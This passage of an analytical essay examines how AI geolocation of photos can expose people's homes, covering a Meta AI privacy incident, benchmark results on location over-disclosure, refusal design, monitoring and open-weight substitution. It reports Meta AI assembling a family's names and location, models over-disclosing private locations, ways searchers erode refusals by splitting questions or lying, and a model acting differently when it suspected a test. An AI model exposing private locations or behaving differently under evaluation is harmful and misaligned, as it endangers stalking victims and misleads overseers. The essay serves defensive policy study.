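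Built-in AI assistants create a newer problem because they can search a platform's posts on behalf of anyone who asks. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and her daughter singing in the car. When she looked at it on Facebook, Meta AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" She clicked, and it named both of her daughters, though she had never published their names on the account. The assistant seemed to have found them in old posts by relatives, including a grandmother's picture of one girl as a newborn.

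Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026) describes further suggestions, including "Where does Kalie Robins live?" According to Robins, the assistant answered by combining old posts about places she had lived with newer information, although the video had no location attached. It also showed her a photo that she believed she had deleted years before.

Meta replied that the feature was meant to help people learn more about posts, and that its answers drew on information the user could already see. It admitted that Robins should not have received the suggestions. Meta also said it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the problem, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026).

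The account rests mainly on Robins's video and screenshots, and it isn't clear how precise the location was. She also asked from her own account, and if Meta's description is right, a stranger would have got an answer based on fewer posts, or none. But Meta's reply doesn't address the main danger, which is that harmless posts can reveal a home once somebody combines them, and a platform that combines them saves a stalker the work. It is also unclear whether the fix only removed the suggested questions or whether the assistant would now refuse the same question if someone typed it.

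This is one of the few harms that a platform can prevent almost entirely by itself. The platform chose to add the assistant, decides which posts it can search, and could bar it from answering where a private person lives. Anyone with a legitimate reason to know could still ask the person.

Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) reports that Muse, a separate Meta assistant that people can connect to other accounts, worked out where a user's family lived from an Amazon delivery address during early testing. The answer went to the person who had connected the accounts, so it exposed nobody to a stranger, but such an answer could still endanger someone whose partner can unlock their phone. Conversations with an assistant can also leak. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* mentions that contractors for Meta came across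 users' names and locations, and that some private prompts had appeared in a public feed.

### Who needs the metadata, and who objects to scanning

The news industry has long objected to stripping. IPTC holds that "embedded metadata should not be removed", partly because it includes captions and copyright notices. Metadata is easy to forge, so it can't prove alone when or where a picture was taken. But a reporter who receives a picture of an attack can check the recorded time and place against the weather and the shadows, and a court may want the same information as evidence.

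The reporter can often ask the witness to send the original file as a document. That fails if the witness is anonymous, has lost the phone or has died. A platform could keep originals for such cases and release them only to courts, but the stored files would be a target for intruders. Tea said it had kept its old pictures to comply with police requirements for cyberbullying investigations.

Stripping metadata also conflicts with preserving provenance, the record of how a picture was made and edited. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed provenance record to the file, and some AI companies use it or similar fields to label the images their models generate. A platform that deletes all metadata deletes the label too. Keeping the label helps only if other platforms read it. IPTC cites a March 2026 study in which Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images as AI-generated, while LinkedIn,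 TikTok and YouTube did not.

As a compromise, platforms could delete the coordinates and keep the provenance record. ImgKey describes a shift towards this among the major platforms and reports that Instagram now keeps C2PA records on most pictures uploaded through its own apps. Facebook was already deleting metadata selectively in 2019, when IPTC observed that it kept ownership fields. A C2PA record can itself include the camera's location, so the platform has to check inside the record as well. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes to authenticate photographs through the camera's hardware and a blockchain run by a consortium. If the proof is stored outside the file, stripping the file's metadata need not destroy it.

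Scanning pictures for visible clues is harder to reconcile with privacy. To warn the woman that her photo reveals her home, the platform has to work out where her home might be, and it would do this for everyone. If it kept the results, it would have a list of likely home addresses that advertisers, police and intruders would value. A messaging service with end-to-end encryption could not run such a check on its servers, because the company can't read what its users send.

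Running the check on the phone avoids most of this if the app sends nothing back. A phone can also compare the photo's coordinates with those of the owner's home before deleting them, which needs no image analysis. The woman on the balcony has switched off location tagging, so her phone would have to analyze the view in the photo. A model small enough to run on a phone will probably miss clues that the much larger model her former partner uses would detect.

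## Do model refusals prevent exposure?

Once the former partner uploads the balcony picture to a chatbot, it is too late for the woman or the platform to act. The developer can still withhold the answer if the chatbot uses a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's own computers. This can protect pictures from any platform, including old ones that other people have copied, and people who don't know that a friend has posted a picture of them. But the model has to recognise which answers to withhold, and tests have found that models often get this wrong.

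### Ways to withhold an answer

A developer can train the model itself to refuse. The developer gives it many example requests with the desired replies, and adjusts its parameters until its own replies resemble them. A refusal here can be a flat no or an answer that names the city instead of the street. The training affects every product built on the model, but nobody can be sure how the model will respond to a picture unlike its examples.

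A developer can also add a filter, a second program that checks the request or the draft answer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train another model on its answers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, a request that triggered a filter went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A filter for photographs could send pictures of private homes to a model that is worse at geolocation.

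Withholding the address isn't enough if the reply explains how to find it. Wang and colleagues examined the refusals of two models and found that over 94% still described the location clues in detail and left out only the coordinates. Such a reply could give the former partner most of the information needed to find the address.

### One limit for every picture

A simpler rule is to cap the precision of all answers. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops a version in which an administrator chooses the finest level of location a service may reveal, such as the city, and a moderating model checks for replies that are more precise.

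To test it, the team built GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 conversations in which annotators asked GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret images, where pictures were taken. The annotators labelled how much each reply revealed, which matters because a conversation can move from a country to a street in small steps. Other models then had to judge when a conversation had revealed too much. Commercial models with written instructions did as well as models trained for the task when the limit was set at the country or city. Models seemed to need special training to catch the name of a restaurant or a building. Those details would matter most to the woman, so in 2024 at least, a developer couldn't protect her just by writing a rule into the model's instructions.

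A cap on how precisely a model can name a location works well for a service with one clear purpose, such as an app that sorts holiday albums and may never need more than the city. In a general chatbot, the same cap would stop a former partner from locating someone's balcony, but also stop a traveller from identifying a famous beach. It would also protect people in small places less, since naming a village of 300 people almost gives the address away, while a large city has hundreds of thousands of homes to search. A limit based on population, such as the smallest area with at least 50,000 inhabitants, would be fairer.

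### What the companies report about recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on the abilities and safety tests of the predecessor to the current GPT-6.2 Astra. The model generally responded more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to forbidden requests that combine text with an image. Its refusals were also much harder to bypass in tests that included biology, violence and cybersecurity. These results are encouraging, but simply asking where someone took a sunset picture may not count as a forbidden request.

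Anthropic tests its models on tracking and surveillance, a category closer to the subject, and updated these tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did worse than Claude Opus 5 on tracking and surveillance in longer conversations, although its overall safety results were similar. The category covers more than photographs, so a model could do worse on it by giving advice about phone trackers, for example. Still, the result shows that a newer model isn't necessarily more careful with requests to find people.

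How a model responds also depends on the product built around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model did better on Anthropic's own website, where the standing instructions include safety rules. Other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions and might leave such rules out.

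Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names cybersecurity and biology as the areas where the current models have strong safeguards against misuse. A company that fears mass casualties has good reason to start there. A filter costs money and blocks some legitimate requests, so developers probably won't build an equally strict one for photographs unless customers or lawmakers press them to.

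A company's own tests may also overstate how careful a model is in ordinary use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites one set of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes as a result. A model that refuses more readily when it detects a test would look safer than it is, though these audits were not about photographs.

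Google publishes similar documents, called model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which covers a predecessor of Gemini 4, describes them as a source on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Outside tests give some idea of how Google's models respond to location questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash topped the ranking by Jiang and colleagues, so it is unlikely to have refused most of the questions.

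### Can a model judge from the picture?

To help the traveller and still protect the woman, a developer needs a model that treats their pictures differently. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested whether models can do this. It uses contextual integrity as its standard, with the person who posted the picture as the source of the information and the searcher as the recipient.

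The researchers started with more than 100,000 photographs from public collections. They used a model to pick out those with something sensitive in them, such as people, protests or private spaces, and then chose 1,200 by hand, favouring subtle clues over famous landmarks. Annotators answered seven questions about each picture:

- How recognisable is the place?
- Did the photographer want to show the location?
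- Did the photographer want to show a particular activity?
- Is anyone's face visible?
- Was the person in the picture with the photographer?
- Does the picture contain clues that the poster probably overlooked?
- How precisely should a model locate it?

The last question used the three levels described earlier, from no location to the exact place. Answering the other six first made the annotators more consistent. Two of them labelled the same 200 pictures, and their agreement on the last question was 0.83 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

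The team then tested 14 models on this benchmark, called VLM-GeoPrivacy. When the models had to choose from the same options with a summary of the annotators' guidelines, the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right level of precision for 66.6% of the pictures. When somebody simply asked where the picture was taken, the best was OpenAI's o3, whose answers matched the annotators' level for 49.7%. That isn't much better than always naming the exact place, which would have scored about 39%, since the error rates imply that the annotators allowed the exact place for about that share of the pictures.

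The table gives the results for five of the models when asked directly. The last column shows how often each model named a location, even just the country, for pictures where the annotators wanted none.

| Model | Matched the annotators | Too precise | Not precise enough | Gave a location when it should have given none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
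| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 matched the annotators almost equally often, but Claude's mistakes mostly affected people like the traveller, while o3's mostly affected people like the woman. The share of matches counts both kinds of mistake equally, even though in the earlier invented example an exposure cost $50,000 and a lost answer cost ten cents. A developer that trained its model only to match the annotators more often would therefore be optimizing for the wrong measure.

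OpenAI said in 2025 that it trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information. The 72% for o3 doesn't necessarily contradict that statement, because "Where was this taken?" doesn't look like such a request.

More capable models were not better at withholding location details. GPT-4.1-mini was too precise 29.5% of the time, against 44.0% for the larger GPT-4.1, probably because it was less sure of the location and more often declined to guess. Of the five models examined more closely, three gave too much detail far more often than too little when a face was visible. When no face was visible, the five models tended to give too little. Developers would want models to be more cautious when a face is visible.

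These results don't show how often models expose people's homes. The test scored how precise an answer was, whether or not it was correct, so a guess at the wrong street counted as over-disclosure. GPT-5 came within 1 km of the true place for 28.7% of the pictures and Claude Sonnet 4 for 10.1%. By the researchers' count, only 2.5% of the pictures, or about 30, showed private spaces, while more than 60% included people who happened to be in view. The annotators also followed the researchers' guidelines, so their answers may differ from what the people in the pictures would have wanted.

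### Does better training help?

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues used the same benchmark in October 2026 to test four small open-weight models, and the newest made much the same mistakes as GPT-5. Qwen3.5-4B was too precise for 43.6% of the pictures and not precise enough for 9.1%.

Writing a privacy policy into the model's instructions helped little. Qwen3.5-4B was still too precise for 41.7% of pictures. With Llama 3.2 11B, the policy cut over-disclosure from 40.7% to 23.9% but raised under-disclosure from 20.6% to 40.7%, and the model matched the annotators less often. Examples worked better in the original study, where GPT-5's over-disclosure rate fell by 24.9% when it first saw three similar pictures with the right level of disclosure. But a developer would need suitable labelled pictures for whatever a user might upload.

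Just before a model starts to answer, it represents the picture and the question as a long list of numbers. Chen and colleagues used a simple formula to predict the annotators' level from this list. With Qwen3.5-4B, the formula was right for 57.6% of the pictures, while the model's own answers matched the annotators' level for only 47.3%. So the list contained information about how sensitive a picture was that the model didn't fully use in its answers.

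The team used this in a method that needs no retraining. They averaged the lists for the pictures at each of the three levels and found a direction, a, that runs roughly from "exact place" to "no location". Each new picture gets a score for its position along that direction:

u = (h − h̄) · a

Here h̄ is the average list over all the pictures used to set up the method. If the score is high, the program adds a fixed correction to the model's internal numbers as the model writes, to push it towards withholding the location. If the score is low, the program adds a correction towards more detail, and if it is in between, the program makes no correction. With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of matches to 58.5% and cut over-disclosure to 30.7%, but under-disclosure rose slightly, to 10.8%.

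Ordinary retraining on labelled examples did even better with this model. It chose the same level of location detail as the annotators for 64.2% of the pictures, was too precise for 13.2% and was too vague for 22.6%. These were small models, and OpenAI or Anthropic might get better results with theirs. The study suggests that developers could greatly reduce over-disclosure by training for it, without making a model nearly as unhelpful as Claude Sonnet 4 was.

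### What the model can't see

A model that matched the annotators on every picture would still sometimes help the former partner. Under contextual integrity, it matters who receives the information. The woman might be glad for her sister to know where the balcony is, but terrified if her former partner knew. The annotators judged each picture without knowing who would ask about it, and the model usually lacks that information too.

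The model also has to infer whether the person at risk would object to sharing the location. A photo of a woman at a balcony railing at sunset may look like it was posted to show off the view. If a friend took it, the friend may have been happy to share the location, but nothing in the photo would show that the woman was not.

The model could ask the man why he wants to know, but he can lie, for example by claiming to be worried about a missing relative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more ready than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Training a model to reject all such claims would be simple, but then people who really are looking for a missing relative would get no help.

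He can also split the search into questions that look harmless. An architecture student might ask about the roofs and a hiker about the hills, and neither deserves a refusal. The danger comes from combining the answers, which the man can do himself. Persistent questioning also weakens refusals in most of the models researchers have tested.

Developers can respond by judging a conversation as a whole. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message shows that the user is dangerous but the conversation gradually does. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better on these than its predecessor. A conversation about a sunset may never show that the user is dangerous. If the man mentions that the woman has blocked him, a careful model has a reason to stop, but if he sends only the picture, it has no such reason.

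### Watching the account

A developer can learn more from an account's history than from a single conversation. Someone who uploads 12 pictures of the same woman in a week and asks where each one was taken is behaving differently from someone planning a holiday. The developer could give that account less precise answers, have an employee review it, or suspend it. OpenAI already has some of the tools for this. It has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, and it has a system that combines warning signs from several conversations. In the Florida case described earlier, OpenAI went further and reported the man to the FBI.

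The main problem is that so few people who ask about locations are dangerous. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million people a year ask a chatbot to locate a picture and that 100 of them are stalkers. A monitoring system that flags 90% of the stalkers and 1% of everyone else would flag 90 stalkers and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would belong to a stalker. Suspending every flagged account would be unjust, and reporting them all to the police would be worse. A proportionate response would be to give flagged users only the city when a picture seems to show a home, since most of them would hardly notice.

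Monitoring works best against people who search a lot, such as someone who sells a tracing service. The former partner has one target and may need only one good answer, which wouldn't show up as a pattern in his account. He can also open a second account or use a different company's model. If he uses an app built on the model, the model's developer may see his requests only mixed with those of thousands of other users, so the app's maker would have to do the monitoring.

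Comparing pictures across conversations also creates a privacy risk. To notice that 12 pictures show the same woman, the company must keep the pictures or some record of them and compare her face or surroundings. An intruder could use these records to learn whom each user was looking for and perhaps where those people live. A developer could reduce the risk by storing only a count of how often an account asked about private homes and deleting it after a few months.

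### What refusals cost honest users

Claude Sonnet 4's answers were too vague for 39.2% of the benchmark's pictures, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5. If people asked a million such questions a year, Claude Sonnet 4 would give 321,000 more answers that were too vague. As a rough estimate using the invented example's values, those extra answers would cost $32,100, at ten cents each, while preventing a single exposure would save $50,000. On these assumptions, a developer should accept many needlessly vague answers to prevent a few exposures.

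Some losses are much larger than the average, though. The benchmark's guidelines called for models to give no location at all for several kinds of scene, including politically sensitive events, unlawful acts and pictures of children. One of the researchers' examples of over-disclosure is a model that correctly places a protest at Ukraine's parliament in Kyiv. Withholding that location could protect the protesters, but a reporter checking whether a video of the protest is genuine needs it, and so does a court examining what the police did there. A rescuer may need an exact location just as much.

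Competition also pushes developers to refuse less. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse them or to add judgemental warnings. Both companies present this as good news, and for most subjects it is. But a tourist and a stalker can ask the same harmless-looking question about a location, so training a model to avoid needless refusals in general may also make it more willing to locate a home.

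Developers could refuse fewer legitimate requests by restricting only the riskiest ones. A model could name the beach, city hall or flood site in a photo, but give only the city for photos of balconies, bedrooms and front doors. Few travellers would be disappointed, but rescuers with a picture taken inside a house would still not get the location they need. Developers could help them by offering full precision to organisations they have checked. Anthropic already does something similar in cybersecurity and biomedical research, where vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 instead of the more restricted Fable 5.2.

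A newspaper or a rescue service could probably pass such a check easily, but a freelance reporter or a small charity might struggle. Vetting an organisation also doesn't vet everyone who works there. A police officer could use the force's access to look for a former partner, so the developer would have to log each search and the force would have to let someone outside the officer's unit read the logs.

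## What is a refusal worth once an open-weight model has the same ability?

A developer can refuse requests and review accounts only when the model runs on its own computers. If the former partner downloads an open-weight model instead, nobody else sees the balcony picture or his question. The value of a hosted model's refusal therefore depends on how many searchers would switch to an open-weight model and how often they would succeed with it.

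### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models by their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

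Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at between four and seven months, whereas in early 2025 it had been between six and ten. These figures average over many abilities, so the gap in geolocation may differ.

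A gap of three or four months gives limited protection, because a searcher can save a photograph and wait. If the best hosted models could locate the balcony in September but every hosted model refuses, an open-weight model might locate it by the new year. The delay helps a woman who is about to move again, but not one who has just signed a two-year lease.

### How well open-weight models locate photographs

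Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *GeoVista* how quickly a small open-weight model can improve. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and gave it web search and a tool for enlarging parts of a picture. They first trained it on about 2,000 examples of tool use that a closed model had helped to write. They then had it guess the locations of 12,000 pictures, awarding four points for the right city, two for the right state or province and one for the right country.

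After the extra training, the small model named the right city 72.7% of the time on GeoBench, the team's own test of more than 1,100 pictures, up from 32.6% before. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% and GPT-5 scored 67.1%.

The test probably favoured GeoVista, because the team collected the training and test pictures the same way. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (Yang and Deng, 2026) tested GeoVista on three other collections, and it did worse than the closed GPT-5.2 on all of them.

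| Test | GeoVista | Closed model | GeoVista's rate as a share of the closed model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoBench, within 3 km | 52.8% | 55.1% (GPT-5) | 96% |
| GeoRC, within 10 km | 10.9% | 13.5% (GPT-5.2) | 81% |
| Im2GPS3k, within 10 km | 25.2% | 32.6% (GPT-5.2) | 77% |
| EarthWhere, within 10 km | 8.8% | 14.5% (GPT-5.2) | 61% |

Two of the larger open-weight models in the GeoGuessr test by Mao and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, scored only 2016 and 1668 points out of 5000 on the championship rounds, compared with 4352 for Claude Opus 4.8. They lost most of their points by giving no answer. On the rounds it did answer, Kimi K2.6 averaged 4670 points, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8 averaged on the rounds it answered. Kimi K2.6 may have skipped the harder rounds, so this doesn't show that it is equally good. But a searcher can press a model to guess or let it search the web, which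 raised Kimi K2.5's score to 3999.

Small models did badly unless somebody had trained them for the task. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, scored 252 points. Small open-weight models are also poor at explaining their guesses. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with those of champion GeoGuessr players. The small models did only slightly better than a program that knew the location and made up an explanation without seeing the picture. Poor explanations would hinder a searcher who relied on them, but the former partner can check a guess against a map.

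The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safeguards are weaker on open-weight models than on closed ones, because people who download the weights can train the refusals out. They may not need to do so for location questions, since the small open-weight models that Chen and colleagues tested often gave too much detail anyway.

### What remains of a refusal's benefit

Let e be the share of dangerous attempts that a refusal stops, as long as the searcher stays with the same model. Of the people it stops, a share s switch to another model or tool, and a share q of those succeed there. The successful switchers account for e × s × q of all attempts, so the share that the refusal really prevents is

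e − esq = e(1 − sq)

In the earlier invented example, refusals stopped 60% of the harm that remained after stripping, or $2.1 million, at a cost of $25,000. If half of the blocked searchers switch to an open-weight model and 80% of those succeed, refusals stop 36% of that harm, or $1.26 million.

| Share who switch (s) | Share of switchers who succeed (q) | Effect | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
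| 0 | – | 0.60 | $2,100,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | $1,260,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.168 | $588,000 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.12 | $420,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.006 | $21,000 |

Refusals remain worthwhile until sq reaches about 0.99, when almost every blocked searcher would switch to the open-weight model and succeed. So a good open-weight model doesn't by itself make refusals pointless. The threshold is lower if harm is rarer. With ten harms a year instead of the 100 assumed in the example, it falls to 0.88.

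The comparisons with GeoVista give a rough idea of q. On Im2GPS3k, GeoVista's success rate was 77% of GPT-5.2's, so it located at most 77% of the pictures that GPT-5.2 located. On the other tests, this upper limit ranges from 61% to 96%. The assumed 80% is therefore plausible for a searcher who switches to GeoVista, though one who tries several tools could succeed more often.

Using averages for s and q also hides who benefits. Suppose determined searchers cause half of the harm, and 90% of them switch, of whom 90% succeed. Impulsive searchers cause the other half, and 10% of them switch, of whom 70% succeed. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.8, but the refusals prevent 34% of the harm instead of 36%, because the people most likely to switch are also the most likely to succeed.

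The difference between the groups is much larger. Refusals prevent 56% of the harm from impulsive searchers but only 11% of the harm from determined ones. They would help someone whose photo a stranger looks up on impulse much more than the woman on the balcony, whose former partner may keep looking for months.

### How many searchers would switch?

Nobody seems to have measured s for location requests. The closest evidence is a survey of about 1,400 software developers, reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Of those surveyed, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the difficulty of setting up and running them. Most people who don't build software for a living would probably find this harder.

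Hardware also limits which models a searcher can run at home. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's predecessor has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, and a typical laptop has perhaps 16 gigabytes. At the same compression, a model the size of GeoVista needs about 3.5 gigabytes and would fit. So a person working alone at home can use a small model already trained for geolocation, but not the best general one.

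People can use open-weight models without running them on their own computers, because some companies host them and sell access. Epoch AI's data, for example, include versions of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 that Fireworks and Together serve. Someone trying to find a person's location may then need only a new account and a credit card.

At present he may not need an open-weight model. In the benchmark of 14 models described earlier, GPT-5 gave too precise a location for nearly half of the pictures and Claude Sonnet 4 for about a ninth, so if one popular chatbot refuses, another may well answer. While this is true, s depends mainly on other hosted models, and the gap between open and closed models hardly matters.

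The history of car theft suggests that a precaution works much better when it covers all the alternatives. West Germany made steering locks compulsory on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell. Britain later required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. A single developer's refusals resemble the British rule, because people can use other models instead. If every popular chatbot refused, the remaining alternatives would take more effort, and some casual searchers would presumably give up.

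The wording of a refusal may matter too. If the chatbot flatly refuses, the former partner learns that an answer exists and that he should try elsewhere. If it names only the city, he may think the picture shows no more than that. He would then be less likely to try another model, but honest users could be misled in the same way. A developer could reduce this problem by stating in its general documentation that its model limits the precision of answers about homes.

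Switching to an open-weight model can also make threats harder to detect. A company that hosts a model can notice them, as OpenAI did in the Florida case. If that man had used a model on his own computer, nobody would have read his messages. A refusal that drives a dangerous person to a private model may therefore remove the only warning. This is a reason to combine refusals with account monitoring, so that the developer at least notices the attempt before the person leaves.

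### Programs built for geolocation

Some of the alternatives cannot refuse. GeoCLIP, the public model mentioned earlier, takes a picture and returns a location. Yang and Deng found that it placed 27.7% of the Im2GPS3k pictures within 10 km, compared with 32.6% for GPT-5.2. The gap was wider on the other two collections, at 8.5% against 14.5% and 8.2% against 13.5%. A free specialised program is therefore a usable but weaker substitute, and running it takes some technical skill.

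Commercial tools can be much more precise. But Raven, the room-matching tool described earlier, would be of little use to the former partner unless he is a police officer or knows one, because its maker chooses its customers. The maker also receives the pictures, so it can log searches and close accounts, much as the developer of a hosted model can.

The greater danger may be a service that sells the same ability to anyone who pays. Its operator could run an open-weight model trained for geolocation behind a simple upload page. Customers would need no skill, which would raise both s and q. But a service that wants paying customers has to advertise and take payments, which gives regulators, app stores and payment companies a way to find it that they don't have with someone running a model on a laptop.

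### What a publisher can do before release

The publisher of an open-weight model can't recall it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes everything the publisher does before release more important.

A publisher can start by testing the model. Before OpenAI released open weights in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst that people could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared its model with open-weight and closed models that were already available. OpenAI also gave more weight to added harm than in earlier releases, because it would have few ways to intervene afterwards. These tests were about severe harms such as biological weapons, but a publisher could test geolocation in the same way.

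Such a test should include web search and some additional training, since GeoVista's starting model more than doubled its success rate with both. A publisher that tested only the released model would badly underestimate what a searcher could do with it a few months later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or form of release.

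Testing prevents harm only if the publisher acts on the result. The publisher could, for instance, write a licence that forbids using the model to locate private individuals. The former partner would ignore it, and the publisher would never find out. A company that builds an app on the model or sells access to it has more to lose, so the licence might stop the kind of upload service described above. Such a licence would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which does not allow restrictions on fields of use. But many publishers already fail to meet that definition. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information it requires.

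A publisher can also delay releasing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model as a hosted service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, Moonshot could still see how people used the model and correct problems. A six-month delay would give the company longer to do this, and would give people time to delete old photographs that the new model could locate.

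But one publisher's delay achieves little if others keep publishing. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December. The gap between the best open-weight and proprietary models would therefore have been at most 177 days, instead of 93, even if every Chinese publisher had held back, and it would still have been 93 if only the American publishers had.

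The last option is to withhold all the weights, or only those of the component that interprets images. Publishing a text-only model would keep many of the benefits of openness. But people who want to read scanned documents or describe pictures to a blind relative would lose a useful tool, and skilled users could attach an image component from another model.

### Could a publisher filter out geography?

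Moonshot tried a more selective measure with Kimi K3.1 Pro. As the company trained the model to write better code, the model also became better at breaking into software, which Moonshot had not intended. According to Maier, Moonshot traced this ability to security material in two stages of training. The company removed the material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts exploited 90.5% of the flaws and the released version 81%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the older Kimi K3 exploited only 33.3%, so the filtered model was still far more capable than the one it replaced.

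This comparison may understate what filtering can do, because Moonshot was improving an existing model that had presumably already learned much about security. Even so, filtering may work less well for geography. Security material is fairly easy to recognise, since much of it consists of exploits, vulnerability reports and exercises, whereas geographic knowledge is spread through captions, news reports, travel pages and films. A filter that removed every hint of what a Portuguese street looks like would also remove much of what a model knows about Portugal.

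A searcher can also put the missing knowledge back. Yang and Deng gave Qwen3.5-122B a library of about 1,400 written clues, drawn from the explanations of GeoGuessr champions and then expanded automatically. Without retraining, the model then placed 14.1% of GeoRC pictures within 10 km of their true location, up from 9.1% and slightly above GPT-5.2's 13.5%. With web search, a model can also look up the name on a restaurant's sign, even if its training didn't cover that restaurant.

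A narrower filter might be worth trying. Knowing that a yellow centre line suggests North America helps a traveller and poses little danger to anyone. Photographs of ordinary homes paired with their addresses are more dangerous and less useful. A publisher could remove property listings from the training data, along with the coordinates attached to photographs of homes. The model would still recognise Lisbon, but it might be worse at telling apart two apartment buildings there.

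Such a filter would not stop a searcher from finding the listing on the web and comparing the windows. A publisher could measure how much it helped as Moonshot did, by training one version with the material and one without. It would compare how often each version found the right building, and check how much worse the filtered one was at reading maps, describing streets and answering travellers' questions. If the filtered version found the right building a tenth less often and was hardly worse at the other tasks, the filter would be a small precaution with little downside.

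### Sites that host weights and companies that run models

Most people who use an open-weight model get it from someone other than its publisher. A hosting site can refuse to carry versions trained to find people's homes, or require an account for downloads. But these versions are hard to tell apart from legitimate research. The GeoVista paper presents its model as a step towards better visual reasoning, yet a stalker could use the model unmodified.

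When one site bans a model, users can upload it to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site that hosts image-generation models, banned models made to imitate real people, and users copied thousands of them to another site. The ban still made the models harder for newcomers to find. A ban on geolocation models would probably have the same modest effect, deterring curious people more than people with a particular victim in mind.

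Companies that run open-weight models for customers have much more control because they receive the picture and the question. They can apply the same filters and account checks as the developer of a closed model. This matters most for the largest models, which hardly anyone can run at home. If these companies refused to locate private homes, a searcher without expensive hardware would have to use a smaller model. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the leading model on a general index of ability.

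These companies have less reason to be careful than OpenAI or Anthropic. They are little known to the public, and their customers are mostly developers who want the model to behave exactly as published. A company that added a strict filter could lose customers to a competitor offering the same weights without one.

### Does one more release make a difference?

Publishers can answer all these proposals with an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that a model adds little risk if it only duplicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. If a popular chatbot will locate the balcony for free, one more downloadable model hardly adds to the woman's danger.

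The substitution formula shows when this argument holds. With the example's figures, successful switching causes $840,000 of harm that refusals would otherwise have prevented. If hosted models refused so rarely that e was 0.1, the same rate of switching would cause only $140,000. The marginal risk of open weights therefore grows as hosted models refuse more often. A publisher that released a model based on today's comparison couldn't withdraw it when the comparison changed.

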